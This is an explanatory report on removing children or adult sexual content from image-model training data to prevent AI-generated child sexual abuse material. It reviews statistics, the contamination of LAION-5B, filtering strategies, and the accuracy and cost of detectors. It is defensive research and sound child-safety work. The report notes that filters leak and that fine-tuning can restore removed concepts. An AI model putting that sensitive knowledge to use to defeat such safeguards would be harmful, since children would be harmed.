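# Filtering children out of image-model training data: protection for closed-weight and open-weight models, and the cost to what the models can draw

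## How image models learn, how they are released, and why training data is filtered

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Since 2022, such models have produced images that pass for photographs, and some people use them to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Several developers and child-safety groups want to prevent this by removing pictures of children, or adult sexual pictures, from the training data before a model is trained. This method is called concept filtering. A developer picks a concept, removes every training image that shows it, and trains the model on the rest. Child filtering is concept filtering in which the concept is any person under 18.

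### From captioned pictures to weights

A developer starts with a large collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. The biggest collections hold billions of them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experimental test of child filtering. The test used diffusion models, a common design with three parts. One part turns the caption into a list of numbers. Another compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers and can turn such a grid back into a picture. The third, the denoising network, learns the link between words and images.

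In each training step, the program compresses a picture and adds random noise to it. The network receives the noisy version with the picture's caption and estimates the noise the program added. The program compares that estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the network's internal numbers very slightly to make the next estimate a little closer. After enormous numbers of repetitions, those numbers connect words to shapes, colours, textures and objects. To make a new picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit, guided by the prompt. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture every time. A prompt may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so researchers count attempts when they measure a model's safety.

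The weights are the model's internal numbers. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the training pictures or the developer's help. What the model has learned about children's faces and bodies overlaps with what it has learned about adults, clothes and rooms, so the weights have no separate "children" part that someone could delete after training. This makes it appealing to filter the pictures before training. A well-trained model can draw the concepts in its training data, so a developer might hope that it won't draw a concept the data lacks.

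### Closed and open weights

Users can reach a closed-weight model only through the provider's own service, which gives the provider a lot of control over how it is used. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used this control with DALL-E 2, released in April 2022. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and checked finished pictures before users received them. It also required people to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system as problems came up. Researchers later got some sexual content past these barriers, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

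If a version of a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the provider can also switch it off for everyone the same day.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and modify it. Four months after DALL-E 2 came out, another company released a comparable image model with open weights. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a built-in filter for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues judge that none of these was a substantial barrier, because the company could not enforce its terms on people it never dealt with, and anyone who had downloaded the model could disable the filter. The model's training data had contained a lot of sexual material, including some CSAM. Versions of the model later became effective tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

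Releasing the weights therefore removes most of the layers of protection. The provider no longer sees prompts or outputs, has no accounts to suspend, and cannot recall the copies. The effect of the training data remains in the weights, so filtering looks especially attractive to a developer planning an open release. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, report in *Harm without limits* (2026) that offenders still prefer models they can run themselves, without moderation, and that fear of being traced puts many of them off hosted services.

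However, the weights can change after release through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new images. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that already work, so it needs only a tiny fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training. Illustrators and businesses fine-tune models to get a house style or a consistent character, but the same process can put back a concept that a developer took out.

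Fine-tuning services slightly blur the distinction between closed-weight and open-weight models. Creţu and colleagues point out that some providers sell fine-tuning on closed models, and OpenAI has offered it for one of its own. The customer gets a modified model without holding the weights. But the provider chooses which kinds of fine-tuning to allow and can inspect the images customers send in, and it can do neither with a model that someone has downloaded.

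### What counts as CSAM

US federal law still uses an older term, "child pornography", for what most specialists now call CSAM. The definition at 18 U.S.C. 2256(8), published on the government's document repository GovInfo, covers any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets one of three conditions. The first is that a real minor was involved in making it. The second is that it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or cannot be told apart from, an image of a minor engaging in such conduct. The third, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full, is that someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. An image model's output can meet either of the last two conditions. CSAM has two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and "AI-generated CSAM" means CSAM that a model made or altered.

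The law on images that show no real child is less settled. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a man whom prosecutors accuse of making such images with an image model. The court held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects private possession of wholly synthetic images at home. The ruling is limited to such possession, and charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending one to a minor all stand, according to El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*. The judges also noted that if a model was trained on photographs of real abuse, its output may have a real victim, but the record in the case did not let them examine this. British law treats all of this material as illegal, however it was made.

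### How much of it there is

Two organisations supply most of the figures, and they count different things.

The IWF counts individual images and videos that its analysts have found and assessed. Its headline number covers material realistic enough for British law to treat it as a photograph; it lists cartoons and similar material separately. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated items as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The other 4,586 were still images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year. The IWF warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the source of those last figures, against reading them as a number of children, because creators often make large sets that show the same child.

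In the newest count, for the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Some of that increase reflects a low count in 2025. If the total rose by 14% that year while videos went from almost none to 3,443, then still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,586. But 6,310 in half a year is a faster pace than in either year. All these numbers are minimums, since the IWF cannot see what people keep on their own machines or share over encrypted networks.

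A smaller set of figures comes from children themselves. Report Remove is a British service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, 420 of its reports included imagery that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The count, from IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), includes images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

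The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) produces far larger numbers. It counts reports to its CyberTipline, where American technology companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation. Reports with some link to generative AI went from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 total comes from files that companies found while scanning training data, so the twentyfold rise from 2024 can't be taken at face value. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total as follows.

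| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services, with no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
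| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what kind | over 133,000 |

Amazon's 1.1 million reports also came from detecting possible CSAM in datasets for training AI, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In January 2026, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* how the public had misread such reports. The CyberTipline form had a single box for "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. Every one of those reports came from an automatic comparison of training files with a database of hashes, digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators already know, but press coverage took them for a flood of AI-made images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its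 matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage were false alarms.

Roughly three quarters of the 1.5 million reports therefore should not be counted as AI-generated CSAM. Later publications have mostly left out Amazon's reports. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) reported that an index launched in November 2026 by the research institute Childlight puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000. That is consistent with NCMEC's total minus Amazon's reports. If it was calculated that way, it still includes the 12,000 training-data reports from other companies and the 133,000 reports of unknown kind. The comparison with 2024 is also unreliable, because some of that year's 67,000 reports may be training-data reports too. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024.

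NCMEC's narrower figure is better to use. It counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM, but 145,000 of those involved someone applying an AI tool to an existing abuse file. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted material had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims from 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

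The harm is real and, by the IWF's count, growing, though well short of what the most quoted number suggests. None of these figures shows how many of the images a training filter would have prevented.

### Why deleting known abuse images is not enough

Amazon's scans are the narrowest form of filtering. Hash comparison finds copies of images that have already been catalogued, but misses abuse images that nobody has reported. Even removing all CSAM from the training data would leave a problem that comes from the way these models work.

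Image models can combine concepts that never appeared together in their training data. A good model can draw a lighthouse knitted from red wool even if it was trained only on separate images of lighthouses and knitting. This ability, called composition, accounts for much of the models' usefulness. But it also means that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and, separately, on adult sexual pictures may be able to combine the two. Creţu and colleagues argue that because the legal definition of CSAM joins two elements, a developer who wants to block the combination has to remove at least one of them from the data. Child-safety groups use similar reasoning when they recommend keeping children out of datasets that include adult sexual content.

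Either removal takes out many innocent pictures, which can reduce a model's generality, the range of legitimate subjects it can draw well. A general model can illustrate a family at breakfast, a school prospectus, a birthday party or a busy playground. Koltermann (2026) explains in a summary of the study, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that pictures of children also show parents, toys and climbing frames. A filter aimed at children therefore removes many pictures of those subjects too. Someone who types "playground" into the filtered model may get a worse picture, even though the request is harmless.

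Anyone deciding whether to use such a filter therefore needs to know how much harder it makes producing AI-generated CSAM, both while the provider keeps the weights and once anyone can download them. They also need to know which legitimate pictures the filter stops the model from making.

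## Choosing what to remove from the training data

The four main options for filtering training data, from narrowest to broadest, are to remove known CSAM, all adult sexual content, all images of children, or all images of people. A broader filter leaves the model less material to combine into AI-generated CSAM, but it also removes more of the ordinary pictures that make the model useful.

### A formal definition

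Earlier filtering projects mostly relied on rules of thumb, which made it hard to say why they failed. Creţu and colleagues therefore formally defined a concept as a yes-or-no property, such as "is a person less than 18 years old", together with a function that labels each picture true or false for that property.

The training dataset, D, is a list of pictures with their captions. The developer chooses a set of concepts to filter, C′. Some pictures in D show at least one of those concepts, and these pictures, with their captions, form the subset D(C′). Filtering removes that subset:

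filtered dataset = D − D(C′)

The definition also includes a concept, c, that the developer does not want the model to draw. Here c is AI-generated CSAM. The filter works if c is very difficult, and ideally impossible, to produce with a model trained on the filtered dataset.

Keeping c separate from C′ is useful because they often differ. For example, a developer can remove "child" or "person" to prevent CSAM.

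Besides choosing C′, the developer has to define each concept precisely, pick a way of detecting it, and decide which parts of the model to train from scratch. The last decision is easy to overlook. Developers usually train only the denoising network and reuse text and compression components that were already trained on data the developers did not filter.

### Removing only known CSAM

Creţu and colleagues treat CSAM itself as the minimum that any filter must remove. The best-known dataset that fell short of this minimum is LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion captioned links to web images. The nonprofit LAION compiled it, and several leading image models were trained on parts of it.

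Until 2023, researchers thought image models made abusive pictures of children only by combining elements of adult pornography and harmless photos of children, according to TRT World. Thiel (2023) then reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained real abuse images. The search at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. The researchers relied largely on matching against databases of known material and did not view the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

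The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so models trained earlier may have learned from pictures that nobody can check now. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel guessed that the total could be two to five times what the search had found. Thiel also said that LAION could have caught every known image while collecting the links if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. It used its own keyword-based filter instead.

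LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. To clean it, LAION (2024) compared its links with more than 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matches. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of those links were probably dead, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only pictures on the hash lists, so Thiel's higher guess could still be right.

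This kind of filter takes practically nothing away from legitimate users, because 2,236 links is about one in every 2.6 million. Removing CSAM also makes a model less likely to replicate specific abuse images or to produce abusive content from an innocent prompt, according to *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that the child-safety nonprofit Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies.

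Trimming a list of links does not stop a model from combining what it learns from separate kinds of pictures. The early models trained on LAION-5B had also learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that future datasets would need something more drastic, such as removing explicit material or pictures of children.

Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. When LAION released the new version, Thiel praised its work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

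### Removing adult sexual content

Stability AI, a London startup, tried a broader filter a year before Thiel's report, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with open weights in November 2022. The company trained the model on part of LAION-5B after running LAION's adult-content filter over the data, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not contain both children and "NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual) material. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," Mostaque wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Stability AI chose to remove NSFW images from the training data and keep images of children.

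Many users called this censorship. One asked in the company's chat channel what had happened to "being a snapshot of the internet", Artnet News reported, and one group planned to raise money for image models without restrictions. Users also complained that they could no longer get pictures in the style of a named artist, and that celebrities had become harder to draw. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, attributes those changes to the way the new version encoded text, not to the filter.

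Mostaque replied that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model with both children and sexual content, and that people who wanted sexual content could add it by fine-tuning. The second point weakens the case for the filter, because an offender could also add sexual content to a model that has already learned what children look like.

The filter also left enough material in the training data for the models to learn to depict nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate it, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports the same of version 2.1. Both papers present rival methods that remove concepts from a finished model, so their comparisons with filtering deserve some caution, but the basic finding that the models still produced explicit images is simple enough to trust. It does not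 establish that the filter was useless, or that the models could produce the "sexually explicit conduct" in the legal definition of CSAM, which is a narrower category than nudity.

Evidence about use is more favorable to the filter. When Kamachee and colleagues searched for sexual content associated with different generations of the model, they found 128 results for the filtered generation and more than 179,000 for an unfiltered one. They call this an association, since the model's design had also changed and users may have disliked the new version for other reasons. Still, a gap that large suggests a leaky filter can make a model much less attractive for sexual images, at least while people have an unfiltered alternative.

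The strict adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter, trained the model further on the newly filtered data and released it as version 2.1.

A more moderate setting removes less. One version of LAION's cleaned dataset also leaves out most adult content, and the filters for that version removed 176 million links, or about 3% of the original. The removed pictures will include some that people want for good reasons, such as nude figure studies.

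An adult-content filter also can't replace a search for CSAM. After a year of working with companies on its guidelines, Thorn warned in *Safety by Design* (2025) that generic adult-content filters may miss signals specific to CSAM. It recommends specialised detection tools and expert review. A developer who relies only on an adult-content filter may therefore leave abuse images in the data.

### Removing all children

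Child filtering removes images of children from the training data. Because CSAM shows a person under 18 in sexually explicit conduct, a filter that detected every child would also remove all CSAM, known or unknown. So would a filter that detected all sexually explicit conduct.

Creţu and colleagues chose to test the removal of "child" because they consider it narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". People disagree about where sexually explicit conduct begins, and an unclear target makes a filter hard to build or check. "Child" has a definite limit, the age of 18. Age isn't always clear from a photograph, but human labellers who sorted 10,000 pictures of people disagreed about the presence of a child in only 63. The researchers also chose this approach because child-safety groups were recommending it in some form and nobody had yet tested it.

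Their definition of a child covers any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and sculpture, and pictures that show only part of the body. It is this broad because a model can combine what it learns from different images. For example, it might learn the shape of a child's body from a statue and the look of human skin from photographs of adults, and then put them together. Partial bodies count because an illegal image need not show a whole child.

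Filtering out only children leaves all the adult sexual material in the training data, so the protection depends on finding nearly every child. The best detectors that Creţu and colleagues tried missed about 6%. Child filtering also doesn't protect adults. A model trained this way may still be good at making sexual images of a real woman without her consent. Filtering out adult content would make that harder.

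The developer loses every picture that includes a child, even in the background. Children appear in about 7% of the pictures in one of the datasets that Creţu and colleagues used. That is more than twice the share of links that LAION removed to filter out most adult content from a version of its dataset, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

Child filtering keeps real children's pictures out of the training data, a benefit separate from its effect on what a model can draw. During LAION's clean-up, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed all those it matched. None of these pictures was illegal, so a filter for CSAM would have left them in.

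### Removing all people

The only well-documented release to use the broadest option came from OpenAI in December 2021. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an image model that the company considered too risky to publish without safeguards, mainly because it could be used for disinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake pictures of real people). OpenAI kept the full model of 3.5 billion weights private and released one of 300 million, called GLIDE (filtered).

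The team collected several hundred million pictures for the smaller model and removed those that showed people, along with many violent pictures and some hate symbols. To build the people filter, the researchers labelled several thousand pictures by hand, trained a classifier on them, and set it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. They found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 pictures. When they tested the finished model with hostile prompts, it never produced a recognisable human.

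Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing people is enough to stop direct misuse, where someone prompts the model without altering it. A model that cannot draw people cannot draw children or naked adults. But the evidence comes from one small, early model that might have struggled to draw people anyway. When the researchers paired the filtered model with a second model trained on unfiltered data, some recognisable facial expressions returned. The filtered model could also still edit existing pictures, and Nichol and colleagues identified the potential misuse of this ability as a subject for further work.

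The filtered model cannot draw a portrait, a crowd or a nurse at work. It also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, although the filters had not targeted either symbol. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset is the cause. The two models were trained on different collections of pictures, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from filtering.

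Removing people did not remove social stereotypes either. The model drew more pink toys and stuffed animals when prompted for "toys for girls" than for boys' toys, and the religious places it drew tended to look like churches.

These losses might be acceptable for a tool that draws furniture or landscapes. Creţu and colleagues point out that such a model is far less general than any existing commercial or open one, so they looked for a narrower filter.

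### Thorn's separation rule

Thorn's 2024 guidelines call for developers to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data, though they are often read as a call to remove children altogether. A developer training an open-source model should make "best efforts" not to include pictures, videos or audio recordings of children in a dataset that contains adult sexual content. The model's training data as a whole should not contain both either. Without this second rule, a developer could keep the two in separate datasets and train one model on each in turn, producing the combination the guidelines are meant to prevent.

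Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study of one widely misused open model, lists two features of the training data that made the model unusually dangerous. One was the presence of CSAM. The other was the mixture of sexual images of adults with harmless images of minors, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately.

The rule is stricter for models built to make people look younger. Under the guidelines, their developers should leave out adult sexual content, not just make "best efforts" to do so. Thorn asks developers of both open and closed models to find and remove CSAM, but it addresses the separation measure to open models only. Its general principles call for all developers to address the risk of having both kinds of content in the data, though they don't prescribe separation.

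A developer can satisfy the rule without removing a single ordinary picture of a child:

| What the training data contains | Follows the separation rule? | Is it child filtering? |
|---|---|---|
| Children, but no adult sexual content | Yes | No |
| Adult sexual content, but no children | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried to remove adult content (the first row) more than a year before Thorn published the rule. The experiments by Creţu and colleagues test removing children (the second row), so their weak results count against only one of the ways to comply with the guidelines. The evidence for removing adult content is thinner and comes mainly from the nudity tests and usage counts for Stable Diffusion 2.

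With either way of complying, "best efforts" with an imperfect detector will leave some of the unwanted pictures in the training data. Thorn's 2025 update still describes composition as a real risk and says more companies need a way to deal with it.

Removing known CSAM has so little downside that no developer has a good excuse for skipping it. Beyond that, the choice depends on what the model is for. A general illustration tool will usually lose less from removing adult sexual content than from removing children, and removing the sexual content also gives adults some protection from fake sexual images. Filtering out children makes more sense when a developer has a legitimate need for adult nudity or sexual content and doesn't need the model to draw children. Removing all people suits only a specialised tool.

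## Finding the images: detection rates, errors and cost

Developers need software to find the pictures they want to remove, because there are billions to check, too many to do by hand. Even the best child detectors miss about 6% of the pictures that show a child, which leaves thousands of these pictures in a small dataset and millions in a large one.

### Matching known files

The simplest method is hash comparison, which developers use to find known CSAM. A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file, so it changes completely if anyone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like, and small edits barely alter it. The Stanford search of LAION-5B used both kinds of hash and a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for pictures that closely resemble a given one, according to *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language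 Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026).

Nobody has a list of every picture of a child, so filtering children out of training data requires a detector that can classify pictures that aren't on any list.

### How well child detectors work

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 such detectors on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) built the larger set from CC3M, Google's collection of captioned web pictures, and describe it in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. They ran an object detector over CC3M and kept the 42% of pictures in which it found a person, including drawn and sculpted people. Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 10,000 of those, judging age by appearance. They found a child in 1,675 pictures and no child in 8,262.

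For the smaller set, Creţu and colleagues labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures in which software had detected a human face. Of the 2,000, 237 showed a child.

Some detectors use only the caption, and the crudest search it for words that refer to children. Searching for one obvious word found about 11% of the child pictures in the CC3M sample, and the longest list of synonyms, matched as whole words, found 46%. A large language model given the same captions found 59%. Caption detectors are limited in how many pictures they can find because many captions never mention the child. In one example from Kireev and colleagues, a child is in the picture but the caption is about a whale washed up on a beach.

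Other detectors analyse the picture itself. Age estimators usually find each face and estimate its age, which doesn't help when a child is facing away or too small to make out. Kireev and colleagues tested a commercial face tool from Amazon, which found no face in 15.5% of the pictures of children. They could increase its detection rate to 84.5% by raising the age cutoff for counting someone as a child, but it then also flagged 72.1% of the pictures without children.

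Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, can use the whole scene. A small open model of this type found 87.9% of the child pictures in the CC3M sample. The face tool did better than that model on LAION-Face, as expected, since every picture in that collection has a detectable face.

The best results came from flagging a picture if either the image detector or the caption detector flagged it. The two detectors tend to fail on different pictures. In the earlier test by Kireev and colleagues, 11.2% of the child pictures were caught only by the caption detector, and another 29.4% only by the face tool.

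The table lists the detectors with the highest detection rates in each class in the benchmark by Creţu and colleagues. The false positive rate comes after the slash.

| What the detector uses | CC3M sample | LAION-Face sample |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% / 5.9% | 67.5% / 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% / 10.9% | 86.1% / 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% / 35.0% | 92.4% / 13.3% |

The LAION-Face figures are less certain. The detection rate of 92.4% is based on only 237 pictures, 18 of which were missed, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower.

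The CC3M figures have a different weakness. The researchers excluded 63 pictures from the scoring because the labellers disagreed about them. That is only 0.6% of the 10,000 pictures, but it equals almost 4% of the number of child pictures. A developer who wants to remove nearly every picture of a child would have to remove the doubtful cases too.

### Why another study reports 99%

*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection rate of 99.0% for a vision-language model closely related to the one in Creţu's benchmark, but on a much easier test. The team searched the captions or descriptions of Instagram posts for words such as "family", "school" and "beach", then picked out 701 pictures with identifiable children and 663 without. They also told the model to ignore cartoons and any child whose face was not visible.

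Those exclusions make sense for the team's purpose of protecting children's privacy, since nobody can identify a child from the back of the head. But a child filter has to catch such pictures, as well as cartoons of children.

Even on the easy test, the detector wrongly flagged 24.4% of the pictures without children. When Caetano and colleagues ran it on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large public collection, it found only 71.7% of the children, with a false positive rate of 16.2%. Some of that drop comes from bad labels, such as adult women labelled "Girl" and pictures of children with no child label. But the detector also missed real teenagers because they looked like adults. So a developer should not expect a 99% detection rate on ordinary web data.

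### How many pictures of children remain

A detection rate of 93.9% sounds high until one multiplies the misses by the size of a dataset. Creţu and colleagues were able to download 2,267,817 CC3M pictures. About 41.9% of those show people, 16.9% of the pictures with people show a child, and the best detector misses 6.1% of the pictures with a child:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800 residual images

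This is a minimum, because it assumes that the object detector overlooked nobody when it sorted out the pictures with people.

LAION-Face has 34,325,695 pictures, and about 11.9% show a child. The researchers could not afford to run the most effective detector on all of them, so they used the one they had chosen for CC3M. On LAION-Face, it finds only 87.3% of the child pictures and misses 12.7%:

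34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000 residual images

With the better detector, the total would still have been about 310,000.

Commercial models learn from far more data. If a set of two billion pictures had the same share of children as CC3M, filtering would leave on the order of ten million pictures of children in it. The estimate is about 8.7 million with the best detector and 18 million with a detection rate of 87.3%.

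### How few examples a model needs

Whether those leftovers matter depends on how many pictures a model needs to learn a concept. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated this number, which they call the imitation threshold, for particular people and art styles. They estimated that measuring it directly, by training many models, each with a different number of pictures of the same person, could cost $10 million for a single concept.

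They used existing models instead. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles, ranging from very rare to very common in the training data. For each one, they estimated how many training pictures showed it, had the model generate 1,000 new pictures, and used software to score how closely these resembled the real ones. Then they ordered each set by frequency and looked for the point where the scores jumped.

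The jump came at 112 to 527 pictures, depending on the model and the set. Verma and colleagues summarise this range as 200 to 600. Fifteen volunteers rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgments of which celebrities the model could imitate agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

If "child" had a similar threshold, the CC3M leftovers would exceed it by a factor of at least 16, and the LAION-Face leftovers by more than 800. These are the detection rates a developer would need to get down to 600 or 200 pictures:

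| Dataset | Pictures with children | Rate needed to leave 600 | Rate needed to leave 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 161,000 | 99.63% | 99.88% |
| LAION-Face | 4.1 million | 99.985% | 99.995% |
| Two billion pictures, same share of children as CC3M | 142 million | 99.9996% | 99.9999% |

A bigger dataset demands a better detector, because the threshold is a fixed number of pictures, not a percentage.

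These rates are only a rough guide, because Verma and colleagues studied named individuals and styles, and "child" is a much broader category. A model might need more pictures to learn it, since children vary so much. It might also need fewer, because it has already learned a lot about people from pictures of adults, and drawing a recognisable child requires less precision than drawing a particular face.

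The method also assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns, which Verma and colleagues doubt. They found that models had trouble imitating some celebrities who appeared mostly in group photographs. Similarly, the pictures of children that detectors miss are often less informative, because the child is tiny, turned away or half out of the frame. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures of children actually contribute to the dangerous ability and improving detection on those. An imperfect detector might then be good enough to stop people from misusing an unmodified model. Still, 519,000 missed pictures is so many more than a few hundred that they would have to be nearly worthless for training to make up the difference.

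### Missed children and wrongly removed pictures

A developer can nearly always find more pictures of children by accepting more false positives, but finding the last few means accepting many more. In the CC3M sample, one combination of detectors found 92.3% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 14.6% of the others. The top scorer found 93.9% and wrongly flagged 35.0%, which meant finding about 27 more pictures of children and wrongly flagging about 1,700 more pictures without any.

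The main cause of false positives was a caption search that matched parts of words, so it flagged captions in which a child-related word appeared inside a longer, unrelated one. On LAION-Face, matching only whole words cut the false positive rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, while the detection rate fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2022, when it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for DALL-E 2. It built the filters much as it had built its people filter, and it favoured recall (the detection rate) over precision (the share of flagged pictures that show the concept). OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always teach a model new things later, but making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

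That reasoning also applies to child filtering, but more harmless pictures are lost. The filter that Creţu and colleagues chose removed 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the pictures show a child. Roughly three quarters of the removed pictures, or about 466,000, had no child in them, and losing that many can make the model worse at other subjects. The 92.3% detector would have left about 12,400 pictures of children in CC3M instead of 9,800. Since thousands remain either way, the extra detection is probably not worth losing so many harmless pictures.

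### What it costs to label the data

The best detector for CC3M takes 0.17 seconds per picture, and the best one for LAION-Face takes 7.5 seconds. Creţu and colleagues calculate that processing two billion pictures one at a time would take 10 to 476 years.

No company would label the pictures one at a time. The faster detector runs on a developer's own hardware, and labelling LAION-Face took eight high-end graphics processors nine days. At that rate, a hundred such processors could label two billion pictures in about six weeks. This is a serious expense, at around 100,000 processor-hours. Creţu and colleagues put the training of the early Stable Diffusion models at tens of thousands of processor-hours.

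The slower detector depends on two commercial services, which may limit how many requests a developer can send at once and therefore how fast the detector runs. Creţu and colleagues estimated that labelling LAION-Face this way would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days. At 7.5 seconds per picture, it would take about eight years, roughly a quarter of their estimate, but that would still have ruled the method out. At the same price per picture, two billion pictures would cost about $1.4 million. That is far too much for most university groups, though a large AI company could afford it.

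Detectors that cost less to run tend to miss more children. Caetano and colleagues tried a lightweight age estimator that used about one eighteenth of the electricity of their main model, but it missed 14% of the children. They also warn that someone could use any good detector to collect pictures of children instead of deleting them.

### Newer detectors

The detectors in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and the vision-language model behind its best CC3M score was small even then. A well-funded developer could probably beat 94% today. But Koltermann reports that in July 2026 Creţu still considered current methods too inaccurate to remove images of children from large datasets.

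General-purpose models have become good at estimating age. Ren (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, compared 34 systems and found that vision-language models beat most of the specialised ones. Their average error was 5.65 years, against 9.88 for the specialised systems. But Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, found that these models often take a shortcut by identifying the person and working out the age from memorised facts. When a model mistakes an unknown person for a celebrity, its estimate can be far off. Most people in web pictures are not famous, so scores on photographs of celebrities may overstate how accurate these models would be on web pictures.

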